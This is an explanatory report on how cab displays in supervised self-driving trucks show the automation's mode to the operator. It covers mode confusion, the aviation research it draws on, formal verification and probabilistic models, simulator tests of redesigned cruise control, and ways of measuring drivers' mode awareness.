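# Displays that tell the operator of a supervised self-driving truck what the automation is doing, and the problem of mode confusion

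## Supervised automated trucks and what their displays show

A supervised automated truck steers, brakes and accelerates by itself while an operator in the cab watches and stands ready to step in. The operator may be a working truck driver using an assistance feature or a test driver in a prototype. Neither can see directly what the software is doing. For a few seconds on a straight road, a truck steered by its automation looks much like one that isn't being steered at all, and the difference shows only when the road bends.

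The operator depends on the human-machine interface (HMI), which is everything the vehicle and operator use to inform or command each other: screens, lights, sounds, vibration, buttons, pedals and the steering wheel. An operator who misses or misreads a signal may believe the automation is doing something it is not, which researchers call mode confusion.

### One journey through the SAE levels

Engineers usually describe driving automation on a scale from 0 to 5, whose current edition is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The levels describe features rather than whole vehicles, as Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* explains, so one truck can operate at several levels in a day. No truck on sale has a feature of every level, but a hypothetical trip from Dallas to Houston in such a tractor-trailer shows how the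 work shifts between the driver and the automation.

In the yard and on city streets, the driver steers, brakes and watches the road. This is Level 0, even if the truck has automatic emergency braking or a lane departure warning, since those features only warn or act for a moment. On the ramp to Interstate 45, the driver switches on adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows down for the vehicle in front. This is Level 1, in which the automation controls speed while the driver steers, watches everything and is responsible for everything. The driver also decides whether this is a sensible place to use the feature, a duty listed in the SAE table reproduced in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*.

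When the driver then adds lane centring, the truck is at Level 2, and the automation controls steering as well as speed. The driver's hands and feet have little to do, but the driver's duty has not changed. In a one-page chart, SAE International (2021) counts the person as driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering", and requires constant supervision.

When traffic slows to a crawl, a Level 3 feature such as SAE's example of a "traffic jam chauffeur" may become available. Once it is on, the system steers, brakes and monitors the road. The driver is no longer driving and may look away, but has to stay available. *Levels of Automation*, from the US road safety agency NHTSA, describes the driver's remaining duty as taking over upon request. This splits responsibility awkwardly, because the system does the driving but the driver must take over in time.

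A Level 4 feature drives the truck on the open interstate, and the driver could sleep in the berth. If the system meets something it cannot handle, it has to bring the truck to a safe stop without the driver's help. It works only within a limited area or set of conditions, whereas a Level 5 feature would work on all roads in all conditions. *Has the Autonomous Trucking Revolution Arrived?* (Fong, 2026), a survey of the American industry, concludes that no one really expects Level 5 soon.

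The important break in this scale falls between Levels 2 and 3, where the person stops being the driver. It is also a hard one to see from the seat. On both sides of it the wheel turns by itself and the truck keeps its lane. ("Responsible" refers throughout to the task of driving. Who is liable after a crash is a question for the law of the place, and the SAE levels do not answer it.)

### Supervised arrangements in trucks

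Level 2 assistance is the plainest arrangement. A working driver hauls freight, uses speed control and lane centring on the highway, and supervises throughout.

The SAE level of a self-driving prototype can be misleading because it is based on what the developer designed the feature to do. A test truck may count as Level 4 even though its safety driver, a trained operator who supervises a system still under test, has the same duty to watch as a Level 2 driver. Developers also keep changing the software that the safety driver supervises, and a misunderstanding can have serious consequences, as when a TuSimple test truck swerved into a highway barrier in 2022 with a safety driver aboard.

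Level 3, also called conditional automation, would let a truck driver do something else until the system requests a takeover. According to Fong, the companies would much rather not settle for Level 3, although it is the easier technical problem for them. One likely reason is that a carrier would save little on wages. It would still have to pay a driver, because a Level 3 feature needs a licensed driver available at all times, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Level 3 Automated Driving*.

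In platooning, trucks follow one another at short gaps under linked automatic control. The driver of the first truck sets the pace. The trucks behind receive its braking and acceleration by radio and match them faster than a person could, and in some versions they also steer themselves. The driver of a following truck supervises with a trailer filling the windscreen and a gap too short to control with the pedals. If a car cuts in, the link may drop and the truck has to widen the gap, so the driver needs to know immediately whether the trucks are still linked.

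### What is on the road in late 2026

Trucks with Level 2 automation are already sold commercially. Freightliner introduced it on its Cascadia highway tractor in 2019. In the United States, conditional automation and platooning are still used mainly in simulators and trials.

Prototype self-driving trucks are hauling paid freight with a person aboard. Volvo trucks running software from Waabi began commercial runs between Dallas and Houston in October 2026 with an observer in the driver's seat, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Volvo, Waabi Start Commercial Autonomous Operations in Texas* (2026). Kodiak AI has worked the same 219-mile lane with safety drivers since 2019. By September 2026, the company says in Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026), its trucks were completing deliveries there, including the city streets at both ends, without the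 observer taking control. Kodiak plans to remove the observer by the end of 2026 if it finishes its safety case, the documented argument that the system can operate safely in a defined environment. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Lines Up Fleets for Driverless Trucking* (2026) reports that the company considered the safety case 99% complete on October 30. The driverless launch had not yet happened on December 1, according to Fisher's *Inside Kodiak AI’s push toward driverless long-haul freight* (2026).

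Other self-driving trucks already run with nobody in the cab. Kodiak's system has driven trucks this way since December 2024 in the Permian Basin, the oil region of West Texas and New Mexico, and 35 trucks there had it by the end of June 2026. Aurora leads on public highways, where it began commercial driverless runs in May 2025. Driverless trucks can also go back to carrying a person. A couple of weeks after Aurora's first launch, Paccar, the maker of Kenworth and Peterbilt trucks, asked for observers to return to the cabs, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). In July 2026 Aurora launched tractors from another maker, International, which it could run without what its *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) calls a "partner-requested observer". Its network then had ten driverless routes across the southern states, according to Lockridge's *Aurora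 Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (2026). At the end of that month Aurora had 25 trucks operating, only a handful of them the new Internationals. Aurora (2026) expected to have 200 driverless trucks by the end of the year.

Operators will not disappear from the cab soon, because new states and new truck models tend to start with a driver aboard. Lockridge (2026) reports in *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules* that California began permitting tests of heavy automated trucks in August. Aurora describes testing with a driver aboard as a required step there. Volvo's tractors with Aurora's software are not due to go driverless until early 2027.

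The companies' term "observer" leaves the person's duties somewhat unclear. Kodiak's observer can take control of the truck. Someone who is behind the wheel only because a truck maker wants a person there may have different duties, and would then need different information from the display.

### Modes, and how an operator can be wrong about them

A *mode* is a state of the automation with its own behaviour and division of tasks between machine and operator. The imaginary truck on Interstate 45 has at least one mode for each level it passes through, and probably more, because many features also have a standby state. For example, lane centring is in standby when the driver has switched it on but it is not steering yet because the camera cannot find the lane markings.

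*Mode awareness* is knowing which mode is active, what it can do and what it requires of the operator. An operator may have only part of this knowledge. For example, a driver may know that lane centring is on but believe that it will follow the cones through a construction zone, when it only follows painted lines.

*Mode confusion* occurs when the operator is wrong about which mode is active or what it can do. Suppose the driver reaches for a bottle and leans on the wheel. In some designs, this cancels lane centring but leaves cruise control running, so the truck continues at 65 mph and feels the same as before. The driver thinks the truck is still steering itself. If the road then curves and the driver does nothing, the confusion has led to a *mode error*, an action or failure to act that would be right in the mode the driver believes is active but is wrong in the actual one. Researchers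 developed much of this idea in aviation, where pilots had the same trouble with autopilots.

The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which engineers designed the automation. A highway truck's ODD might be certain interstates in Texas in anything short of heavy rain. The truck would leave this ODD if it took an exit ramp, or if it stayed on the interstate and the rain became heavy. The operator can easily notice an exit ramp, but when rain worsens gradually, a display may be the only way to learn that the truck is outside its ODD.

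A *takeover request* is a signal from the vehicle for the operator to resume driving. According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry body, vehicles typically issue one when the required conditions no longer hold or the feature can no longer do the driving. For example, when a traffic jam clears and the truck's speed rises above what its traffic jam feature can handle, a chime and a message prompt the operator to resume driving.

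A *silent failure* is a failure or limit of the automation that triggers no warning. Even at Level 3, the Alliance allows for rare situations, such as a mechanical fault in the vehicle, in which the driver must take over although the feature may issue no request. At Level 2, the camera may pick up a line of old road paint, and the truck may drift along it toward the shoulder while the lane-centring icon stays lit. The icon is correct because lane centring is still active, so an operator who knows the mode must still watch the road to notice the drift and correct it.

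### The channels in the cab

Most information about the automation appears in the instrument cluster, the panel behind the steering wheel. Until a few years ago, this was a small screen among analog gauges, and a separate unit on the dashboard used a few basic icons for assistance features, for instance to show that the truck was in cruise at 65 mph. Transport Topics' *Truck Cabs Adopt Larger Displays To Boost ADAS Integration* describes newer clusters, which show alerts from advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS) beside the speedometer on a larger screen. A warning about following too closely appears in yellow or orange, a lane line changes colour when the truck begins to drift over it, and these warnings turn red when the situation becomes critical.

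The cluster's main weakness is that the operator has to look down at it. Other displays avoid this. A head-up display projects symbols onto the windscreen or a small pane of glass, near the line of sight to the road. A light strip is a row of lamps, often along the base of the windscreen or in the steering wheel rim, whose colour shows the mode. The operator can notice it from the corner of an eye, but it can convey little information because only its colour, brightness and movement can change.

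Operators can hear a warning wherever they are looking. In the trucks that Transport Topics describes, the beeps come closer together as a conflict grows, until they merge into a steady tone. However, operators have to learn what each beep means, and a cab may have several. Speech can name the problem or the action, but it takes a second or two to finish and competes with the radio and the engine. Operators can feel vibration in the seat or the wheel without looking or listening, but they miss wheel vibration if their hands are off the wheel, and seat vibration has to stand out from the shaking of the road. The trucks in Transport Topics also alert the operator through their motion, with a corrective nudge at the wheel or a touch of the brakes.

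Nearly everything in that description concerns the traffic around the truck. A red lane line warns that the truck is leaving its lane, but it does not show whether the automation or the driver was supposed to be keeping it there.

### Three messages

Displays about the automation itself can convey three messages, which are worth distinguishing because not all experiments test the same one.

A display can give the operator three kinds of message. The first is which mode is on, which a green steering-wheel icon or a strip that glows blue shows. The second is how well the automation is working at the moment. A bar that shrinks as spray covers the camera could show this, as could lane lines that fade on the screen as the camera detects them less reliably. The third is what the operator must do, such as keep hands on the wheel, watch the road or take over now.

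A display can convey one of these messages correctly and still leave the operator wrong about another. The blue strip looks the same on a clear road and in spray. A "hands on wheel" prompt gives a correct instruction but doesn't show whether lane centring is still steering. A lamp that lights up when the self-driving system is engaged would indicate the same state in a prototype truck and in the finished Level 4 version. But the prototype's safety driver must watch everything when the lamp is lit, while someone riding in the finished truck would not have to do anything.

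### How truck work differs from driving a car

Most experiments on these displays have tested ordinary motorists in cars or car simulators, so the differences between a car trip and a truck driver's shift affect how well the results apply to trucking.

One difference is how long the operator watches the display. US federal rules allow a freight driver up to 11 hours at the wheel in a shift, and some routes use all of it. Aurora says human drivers struggle to complete its 600-mile run from Fort Worth to El Paso in a single day (Trucking Dive, 2025). An operator on such a run may look at the same icon for most of a day, and again on the same road the next day. That should make the symbols familiar, but it also leaves more time for the operator's attention to wander. A chime that is only noticeable in an hour-long experiment may also become very irritating by the ninth hour of a shift.

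Trucks also differ from cars in mass. A loaded American tractor-trailer can weigh 80,000 pounds, the figure Lockridge (2026) uses in *Tesla Wants a Self-Driving Semi. Are Cameras Enough?* when asking whether a car's automation would suit a truck. That is about twenty times the weight of an ordinary car, so a truck moving at the same speed has about twenty times the energy to shed. A truck has more and bigger brakes, but it still needs considerably more road to stop, and its air brakes take a moment to build up pressure. At 65 mph, a truck travels about 190 feet while its operator spends two seconds working out which mode is on. Swerving sharply is a poor alternative to braking because the trailer may roll over or fold against the cab. Takeover requests may therefore need to come earlier in a truck than in a car.

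Fleets buy the equipment, so the driver who uses the display has usually not chosen it. The trucking industry's guideline on collision-warning interfaces is meant to help equipment owners decide what to buy. Transport Topics reports that the guideline is under review for possible revision. A driver may also get a different truck from one week to the next, with another maker's icons and beeps. However, a carrier can require its drivers to train on the system before they take it out, while a car dealer can only recommend training.

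## Theory: how operators lose track of the automation's mode

The theory of mode confusion comes mostly from research on airliners. By the early 1990s, pilots of newer jets could program a flight management system to fly a route from takeoff to landing, and their work had shifted from handling the aircraft to supervising it. The automation surprised even experienced crews. In 1995 Nadine Sarter and David Woods, of Ohio State University, published an explanation of these surprises that researchers later applied to cars.

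Earlier work on mode errors had dealt with simple devices such as word processors. A word processor changes mode only when someone presses a key, and it does no harm until someone types the wrong thing. Sarter and Woods argued that cockpits had come to differ in several ways, each making the others worse. Engineers had added so many modes that pilots had at least five ways to change altitude. The automation could also change mode without a command, for instance when the aircraft reached a programmed altitude. Feedback was weak because the mode labels were spread across several displays and a wrong setting might have no visible effect for a long time. A pilot who did not command a change has little reason to look for the label that shows it.

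With automation of this kind, an operator can also commit a mode error by doing nothing. When an autopilot can fly for hours on its own, a pilot who wrongly believes it will level off does not intervene. Someone supervising a self-driving truck can make the same kind of error.

Sarter and Woods's main example was the crash of an airliner at Bangalore in 1990. By their reconstruction, the pilot selected a lower altitude when the aircraft happened to be within 200 feet of the previously entered one. This would have been harmless at any other moment, but within those 200 feet it put the autopilot into "open descent", a mode that idles the engines and ignores programmed altitude limits. The crew discovered this ten seconds before impact, too late for the engines to recover.

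They had also tested 20 airline pilots in a simulator. When the pilots had to abandon a takeoff, 13 of them did not realise that the automation was controlling the engines' thrust, and only four handled the automation entirely correctly. Later the simulated aircraft lost the radio signal that guides it down to the runway, and the corresponding symbols vanished from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display. People are evidently bad at noticing that a symbol has disappeared, and this matters because many vehicle displays signal the end of a mode by removing a symbol.

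A mode error requires both a user who loses track of the mode and a machine that interprets the same input differently in different modes, according to *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter in the book *Behind Human Error*. Pilots' carelessness alone therefore does not explain these errors.

### The same problem at the wheel

A car or truck has fewer modes than an airliner, but it can leave its lane within a few seconds, so a driver has less time than a pilot to notice a mistake.

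Partial drop-out, in which automatic steering ends but speed control stays on, is a common cause of mode confusion. *A Hidden Markov Framework to Capture Human–Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles* (Janssen et al., 2019) describes it in the Tesla Model S. Pressing the brake returned the whole car to manual control, but turning the steering wheel ended only the automatic steering and left adaptive cruise control running. The imaginary truck driver who leaned on the wheel while reaching for a bottle had likewise turned off the steering but not the speed control.

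In *Adaptive automation*, Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter (2018) studied distraction by creating an extreme case of partial drop-out on a desktop car simulator. The car held 70 km/h throughout. In one condition, the automatic steering switched off whenever the driver had looked away from the screen for 1.5 seconds. A bar on the simulated dashboard turned from green to yellow to red as this happened, while the driver was not looking at it. The 31 participants knew the rule in advance, but their largest deviations from the lane centre were still greater than in the opposite condition, where the automation took over the steering when they looked away.

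Drivers can also mistake the mode when one control has several effects. In the Model S, one pull on a lever switched on adaptive cruise control and two quick pulls added steering. If the second pull did not register, the driver could sit back, believing the car was steering when it wasn't. *Human-Automation Interaction Design for Adaptive Cruise Control Systems of Ground Vehicles* (Eom and Lee, 2015) describes the usual arrangement for pedals, in which braking cancels cruise control until the driver presses "resume", but pressing the accelerator only suspends it until the driver releases the pedal. A driver who has learned one of these rules may well apply it to the other pedal. The position of a control can also cause mistakes. *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues, 2025), a study by the Dutch research organisation TNO, describes a Tesla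 on real roads that sped up when its driver meant to signal a lane change, because the automation lever was just below the indicator lever.

Modes can also look alike on the display. In *Mode Awareness Interfaces in Automated Vehicles, Robotics, and Aviation*, Dönmez Özkan, Mirnig and colleagues (2021) reviewed 103 publications and found that designers most often show the mode in words, but have no common vocabulary for it. A truck driver may therefore see "assist" in one cab and "auto" in the next without knowing whether they mean the same thing.

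The vehicle's movement can also mislead the operator. Van der Ploeg and colleagues give the example of a car that slows on an incline while its driver assumes adaptive cruise control is braking for traffic ahead. This is probably more common in trucks, since a loaded truck slows on climbs that would barely slow a car.

Finally, people forget whether the automation is on. *A Framework for Analysing Driver Interactions with Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Shaikh and Krishnan, 2013) cites research in which up to a third of drivers had at some point forgotten whether adaptive cruise control was on.

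Better icons would help with only some of these problems. A driver who expects lane centring to follow traffic cones, for example, is more likely to learn otherwise from training than from a symbol. Van der Ploeg and colleagues distinguish such gaps in knowledge from misperceptions of what the system is doing. They add another cause, failing to see the danger in how the system works, as when a driver looks away because the system seems able to cope with merging traffic.

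### Searching for mismatches by computer

Designers can find some of these traps before anyone drives the vehicle by using a method that Degani and Heymann developed in the early 2000s. The method relies on state machines. A state machine lists the conditions, or states, that something can be in and the events that move it from one to another. A lamp with a push switch, for example, has two states (on and off) and one event (pressing the switch).

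The analyst writes one state machine for the automation and another for what the operator believes about it. Both go through the same events, such as a button press or the loss of the lane markings. If the operator believes one thing and the automation is doing another, the analyst has found a possible mode confusion and the sequence of events that leads to it. Degani and Heymann also included the interface and the operator's tasks, and developed a procedure for finding the least information a display must contain for the operator to do those tasks correctly.

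*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) used a computer to make the comparison. The test case came from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulated DC-9 and MD-88 jets. One captain, cleared to climb to 5,000 feet, dialled in that altitude, which armed the "capture" function that levels the aircraft off. As the aircraft approached 5,000 feet, the autopilot automatically switched to a levelling-off mode and disarmed capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb. This took the autopilot out of its levelling-off mode, and with capture disarmed, nothing would stop the climb. "Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said as the aircraft passed 5,000 feet. It levelled off about 500 feet too high. The only sign of the problem had been a change from "ALT" to blank in a small window on the panel.

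Rushby described the autopilot with two variables, which of four climb modes it was in and whether capture was armed. He described the pilot's belief more simply, as a rule that capture, once armed, stays armed until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot disarms it. A program tried every possible order of button presses and flight events, checking after each step whether the belief still matched the autopilot. It found the captain's sequence in a quarter of a second.

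Repairing the design turned out to be harder than finding the fault. Rushby tried a repair that other researchers had proposed after analysing the autopilot by hand, and the program found a new mismatch that they had not reported. The next repair exposed another. Only after a further change did the search run through every reachable combination without finding a disagreement. There were just seven of them in this tiny model, but engineers routinely use the same technique on computer hardware designs with tens of millions of states. (Rushby did not know how closely the model matched the real autopilot and offered it only to explain the method.)

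The model can also include a display. Rushby added a forgetful pilot, whose belief could flip to the wrong value at any moment, and a light that was on whenever capture was armed. When the pilot read the light before every action, the program found no case where an action had a result the pilot did not expect.

### A truck with one icon for two states

The method can be applied to an invented truck with three states: manual, speed only, and speed and steering. Its display has a single "on" icon, which is dark in manual and lit in both automated states. The driver may believe the truck is in any of the three states, which gives nine pairs of actual and believed state. The table shows which pairs remain possible for a driver who has just looked at the display and knows what the icon means.

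| Actual state | Driver believes | Possible with one "on" icon? | Possible with a separate steering indicator? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Manual | Yes | Yes | Correct |
| Manual | Speed only | No | No | Nobody controls the speed |
| Manual | Speed and steering | No | No | Nobody controls speed or steering |
| Speed only | Manual | No | No | Truck holds its speed unexpectedly |
| Speed only | Speed only | Yes | Yes | Correct |
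| Speed only | Speed and steering | Yes | No | Nobody steers |
| Speed and steering | Manual | No | No | Driver and truck both steer and control speed |
| Speed and steering | Speed only | Yes | No | Driver and truck both steer |
| Speed and steering | Speed and steering | Yes | Yes | Correct |

The single icon reliably shows whether any automation is on, which rules out four of the six mistaken pairs. In one of the remaining two, the truck is steering but the driver believes that it isn't. This is fairly harmless, because the driver steers as well and feels the wheel resist. The dangerous pair is the other one, in which the truck controls only its speed but the driver believes that it is also steering.

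A search would reach that pair in two steps. First, the driver switches on speed control and steering together, and the icon lights up. Then the camera loses the lane markings and steering drops out. The icon correctly stays lit because speed control is still on, but the driver still believes steering is on too, since nothing on the display contradicts that.

Now suppose the designer adds a small steering-wheel symbol that is lit only while the truck is steering. The two automated states no longer look the same, so a driver who checks the display can tell them apart, and only the three correct pairs remain. If the symbol instead showed only that the driver had switched lane centring on, it would stay lit while the feature was in standby, and the dangerous pair would return.

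### How often an operator might be wrong

A search of this kind can show that a mismatch is possible, but not how often to expect one. A rough calculation can help estimate that. Suppose, using invented figures, that steering drops out six times in a shift and the driver has a 5% chance of missing each change. The chance of noticing all six is 0.95⁶, or about 74%, so the chance of missing at least one is about 26%. This rises to about 79% over a week of five such shifts.

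The designer can cut the chance of a miss in one shift to about 14% by halving the miss rate, perhaps with a better signal. Halving the number of drop-outs has nearly the same effect and requires no change to the display. The calculation assumes that misses are independent, which is doubtful. A tired driver would probably miss several drop-outs in the same shift, so fewer shifts would include a miss, but those that did would include more of them.

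Janssen and colleagues offer a more general way to do this. They use a hidden Markov model, a standard statistical tool for a process that moves between states that an observer cannot see directly. Each state produces observations, which are imperfect evidence of that state. Here the hidden states are the vehicle's modes, and the driver's beliefs take the place of the observations.

The model needs two sets of probabilities. The first, *a*<sub>ij</sub>, is the chance that a vehicle in mode *i* will be in mode *j* at the next step. The second, *b*<sub>ik</sub>, is the chance that a driver whose vehicle is in mode *i* believes it is in mode *k*. For each mode *i*, each set must add up to 1. When the invented truck is in speed-only mode, for example, its driver might be right 94% of the time, believe the truck is also steering 5% of the time, and believe it is in manual mode 1% of the time.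 Multiplying the 5% by the share of the journey the truck spends in speed-only mode gives the share of the journey during which the driver wrongly relies on it to steer.

Janssen and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of wrong belief, using terms from signal detection theory. In a *miss*, the driver believes the automation is on when it is off, and fails to act. In a *false alarm*, the driver believes they need to act when the automation is already handling the situation. In the truck example, the dangerous pair is a miss and the harmless one is a false alarm.

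In an ordinary hidden Markov model, each belief depends only on the current mode, but real drivers carry beliefs over from earlier. Janssen and colleagues therefore split a mode according to how the driver got there. Their model of the Tesla has three versions of "adaptive cruise control only". The driver may have chosen it, may have pulled the lever twice and had only one pull register, or may have turned the wheel in the hope of taking over completely. The car behaves identically in all three, but the driver is likely to believe something different in each. The model therefore has at least six modes for a car with four.

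Janssen and colleagues also trace how a driver's belief about the mode changes along a stretch of road. The driver whose second pull of the lever did not register may discover the mistake when the car fails to follow a curve, and pull the lever twice again. On a long straight highway, the same mistake could last much longer. Predicting how long would require numerical probabilities, but Janssen and colleagues work through their cases with symbols. They propose that researchers estimate the probabilities by watching for actions that do not fit the mode.

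### Tests of redesigned cruise control

A group at Kookmin University in Seoul tested whether interfaces that pass a formal check confuse drivers less. The group studied adaptive cruise control, which in most cars has six internal states: off, armed (switched on but with no speed set), cancelled (usually by the brake), overridden by the accelerator, holding a set speed, and holding a gap to the vehicle in front.

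A display combines these states into fewer modes. The group's rule was that two states may share a mode only if the same driver action leads to the same displayed result from both. The conventional three-mode interface, with "off", "standby" and "active", breaks this rule. Pressing "resume" in standby restarts cruise control if the driver had cancelled it, but does nothing if the system is only armed. In the second case, the driver might wait for the car to brake behind someone cutting in, and it would not.

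Lee and colleagues first fixed this by splitting standby into its separate states, giving the interface five modes. According to Eom and Lee's summary of the simulator tests, drivers confused the modes less often than with the conventional version. But five modes were a lot to learn, and the researchers concluded that clarity mattered as much as formal correctness.

Eom and Lee therefore changed the cruise control itself. They removed the armed state, so that one button press turned the system on and set the speed, and they made both pedals cancel it. This left three modes, "off", "cancelled" and "active". They compared this design with the five-mode interface and with a conventional four-mode one, which breaks the rule in a minor way.

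Forty people with driving licences but little experience of cruise control drove all three versions in a fixed-base car simulator, in varying order. The simulated car steered itself. Each drive contained ten events, such as a vehicle cutting in or a red light. After each event the experimenter covered the display, paused the simulation and asked which mode the system was in, then uncovered the display and asked again. This produced about 400 answers for each version with the display covered and 400 with it visible. The last column of the table gives the number of misses, meaning answers in which the driver thought cruise control was active when it was not.

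| Interface | Passes the formal check? | Wrong before looking | Wrong after looking | Misses before / after looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional four-mode | No | 66 (16.5%) | 33 (8%) | 12 / 1 |
| Five-mode | Yes | 66 (16.5%) | 40 (10%) | 20 / 4 |
| New three-mode | Yes | 18 (4.5%) | 4 (1%) | 13 / 4 |

The new design reduced errors by almost three quarters before drivers looked, and all 40 preferred it. The five-mode interface also passed the check but did no better than the conventional design that failed it. So passing the check was not enough, and the improvement probably came from the simpler system. Some of the improvement may be an artefact of the test, since a driver who guesses is more likely to be right with three options than with five.

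The redesign showed no sign of reducing misses, the more dangerous mistake. Drivers made 12 with the conventional interface and 13 with the new one, though these counts are too small to show that the two designs are equally risky. Most of the new interface's improvement came from making it impossible to mix up armed and cancelled, and from reducing false alarms, in which drivers thought that an active system was off.

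Looking at the display usually helped. The one exception was in the five-mode version, where drivers mistook armed for cancelled in 5 of 43 cases before looking and 11 of 43 after. Eom and Lee attribute the increase to the colours, orange for one mode and red for the other, and to drivers not understanding why only one mode showed a set speed. A formal check could not have predicted this, because it treats orange and red simply as different.

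The rule about driver actions also misses confusion about the driver's duties, because it tests only whether drivers can predict what a button will do. If every button in the invented truck had the same displayed effect in both automated states, the truck's single "on" icon would pass, even though the driver might not know that they have to steer. To catch this problem, the analyst has to write the driver's duties into the model, as Degani and Heymann's approach allows.

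### What the model assumes about the driver

Any result of this kind applies to the model the analyst wrote. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, describe formal verification as proving things about "an appropriately scaled model" of a system. The person is usually the most simplified part of that model. Rushby acknowledges that the method does not cover an operator who has trouble recalling the right mental model or has too much to attend to.

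Researchers have tried to model the person in more detail. Shaikh and Krishnan modelled a convoy of vehicles with adaptive cruise control and asked whether a tired driver would keep a safe stopping distance. They took reaction times from separate experiments, and because nobody knew how fatigue and the other influences combine, they had the program try several possibilities. They did not validate the resulting driver model, which they present as a record of their assumptions. Their program also explored only a limited number of steps, so finding no failure showed only that the modelled convoy was safe for that many steps. Bolton, Zheng and Kang, in *A formal method for including the probability of erroneous human task behavior*, add the likelihood of human error to such checks, but that likelihood still has to be measured.

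The hardest thing to model may be whether the driver looks at the display at all. Rushby's forgetful pilot was safe because the pilot read the light before every action. In the truck example, the driver's error is to do nothing after the steering drops out, so a rule about looking before acting never applies. The steering-wheel symbol that removed the dangerous pair from the table would go dark at that moment, but Sarter and Woods's pilots sometimes took minutes to notice that a symbol had disappeared in front of them. A chime when steering ends would be more likely to reach a driver who is watching the road or the bottle, but a state-machine model does not distinguish the chime from the vanishing symbol.

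## How researchers measure whether an operator knows the mode

The hidden Markov model requires the probability that a driver holds each belief about the mode. Researchers cannot observe beliefs directly, so they have to infer them from what people say and do. They have no standard way to do this, according to Plum and Shi's *Raising Awareness for Confusion* (2025), a paper from Germany's Federal Highway and Transport Research Institute.

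Researchers also disagree about what to measure. Some define mode awareness as knowing only which mode is active now, while others include knowing what every mode in the vehicle does. The driver who expects lane centring to follow traffic cones would pass a test of which mode is active but fail a test of what each mode does.

### Asking the operator

The most direct method, called a freeze probe, is to stop the drive and ask the driver which mode is on. Eom and Lee did this by pausing their cruise control simulator and covering the display before they asked. Asking with the display covered tests what the driver already believes, while leaving it visible tests whether the driver can read it.

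*Who is driving?* (De Goede, Cleij and colleagues, 2025), a study by the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, also used freeze probes. The researchers searched the manuals and owners' forums of two cars on sale for features likely to confuse drivers, then built mock-ups of those features in a virtual-reality car simulator. Van der Ploeg and colleagues describe the results as promising for the technique.

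Asking participants about the mode draws their attention to it. After the first pause, they know what the experimenter is interested in and may check the display more often than usual. A question can also end the confusion it was meant to detect. Van der Ploeg and colleagues describe a road study of the Tesla Model S in which drivers often discovered their mistake because a researcher prompted them or the car did something unexpected, not because of the display.

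A questionnaire after the drive avoids interrupting the driver but relies on memory. Self-ratings have a worse problem because people cannot report a misconception they don't know they have, as Kurpiers and colleagues (2020) point out in *Mode Awareness and Automated Driving*. A driver who wrongly believed for ten minutes that the truck was steering may sincerely report that the mode was always clear. Factual questions are better, but the researcher has to anticipate every likely misunderstanding. Giving the same test before and after a drive is also risky, because recalling the answers the first time can improve people's knowledge.

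Thinking aloud, in which participants say what they are thinking as they drive, can reveal misunderstandings that nobody anticipated. Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025), in *Mind Over Matter*, combined it with observation and long interviews, and traced many of their drivers' errors to preconceptions about the automation. Observation alone would hardly have revealed those preconceptions. But the instruction to talk may change what people think about and interfere with their driving, and one person's commentary is hard to compare with another's. Drivers who feel sure of the mode may never mention it, even if they are wrong.

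### Watching what the operator does

Researchers often measure gaze because drivers have to watch the road at Level 2 but not at Level 3. If drivers look away for long periods at Level 2, they may think they are at Level 3. Researchers need a baseline for comparison, usually the same person's gaze in manual driving. Even with a baseline, an eye tracker can't show what the driver is thinking about. If researchers count only glances at the road ahead, drivers also score lower when they look down to check the mode.

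Researchers can also measure how much drivers engage in a task other than driving. Forster, Geisel and colleagues (2020), in *Engagement in Non-Driving Related Tasks as a Non-Intrusive Measure for Mode Awareness*, gave 49 people in a driving simulator a task that occupied their eyes and hands, which they could do whenever they felt safe and comfortable. The participants did more of the task at Level 3 than at Level 2, which suggests they could broadly tell the two apart. But they also did more of it at Level 2 as the experiment went on, until the increase levelled off in the third of five blocks. Their duty to supervise had not changed, so the increase may simply reflect growing comfort with the car.

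Hands on the wheel are harder to interpret. A driver who grips the wheel at Level 3 may think the car needs help with the steering, but Kurpiers and colleagues note that it may also be for comfort or out of habit. In a truck that sounds an alarm when the driver lets go, the driver may be holding the wheel only to keep the alarm from sounding.

Researchers record how long drivers take to look at the road, grasp the wheel and begin to steer or brake after a takeover request. These times are easy to measure, but drivers may be slow because they are tired, inattentive or unskilled rather than confused about the mode. Drivers also learn from the request that they have to take over, so a driver who was wrong about the mode until then may still respond quickly.

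In a silent failure, the automation fails without warning the driver, who has to notice the problem and know that intervening is their job. This is a more demanding test than a failure with a warning, though a driver who knows the mode may still fail it through inattention. It works properly only once per person, because participants who have experienced one silent failure will probably watch for the next. Kurpiers and colleagues rule out staging one on a public road.

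Some researchers record heart rate or the skin's electrical response, on the theory that confusion causes stress or mental effort. These measures might detect drivers who are unsure of the mode, but they seem less likely to detect drivers who are confidently wrong, who may be in more danger.

### When behaviour and belief differ

Many studies infer mode awareness from behaviour that suits the mode, and confusion from behaviour that does not. Plum and Shi argue that neither inference is safe. In their example, a driver answers a text message from their spouse while using a Level 2 system. The driver may believe the car is at Level 3, or may know it is at Level 2 and decide that the message matters more. Boos, Feldhütter and colleagues (2020), in *Mode Errors and Intentional Violations in Visual Monitoring*, draw the same distinction between an accidental mode error and a deliberate failure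 to supervise. A clearer mode display might help with accidental errors, but it would give no new information to a driver who already knows the mode and texts anyway.

Eye tracking can miss mode confusion when the operator keeps watching the road. For example, an operator with twenty years of manual driving may believe that a Level 3 feature is on when the truck is at Level 2, but still watch the road out of habit. The mistake might appear only at a construction zone, where the operator sees the lane markings end and waits for a takeover request that never comes.

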